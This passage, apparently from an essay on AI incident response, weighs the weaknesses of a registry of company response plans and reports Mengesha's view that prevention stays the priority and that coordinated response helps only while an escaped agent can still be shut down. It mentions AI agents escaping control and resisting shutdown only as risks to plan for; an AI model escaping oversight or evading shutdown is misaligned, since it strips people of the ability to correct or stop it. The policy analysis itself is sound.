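A registry would have weaknesses of its own. Companies could file vague plans, and they could not plan for failures that nobody had imagined. People would learn to ignore a trigger that went off too often. Mengesha accepts that prevention should remain the priority for existential risks. A coordinated response can limit the damage from an escaped agent only while people can still shut the agent down.
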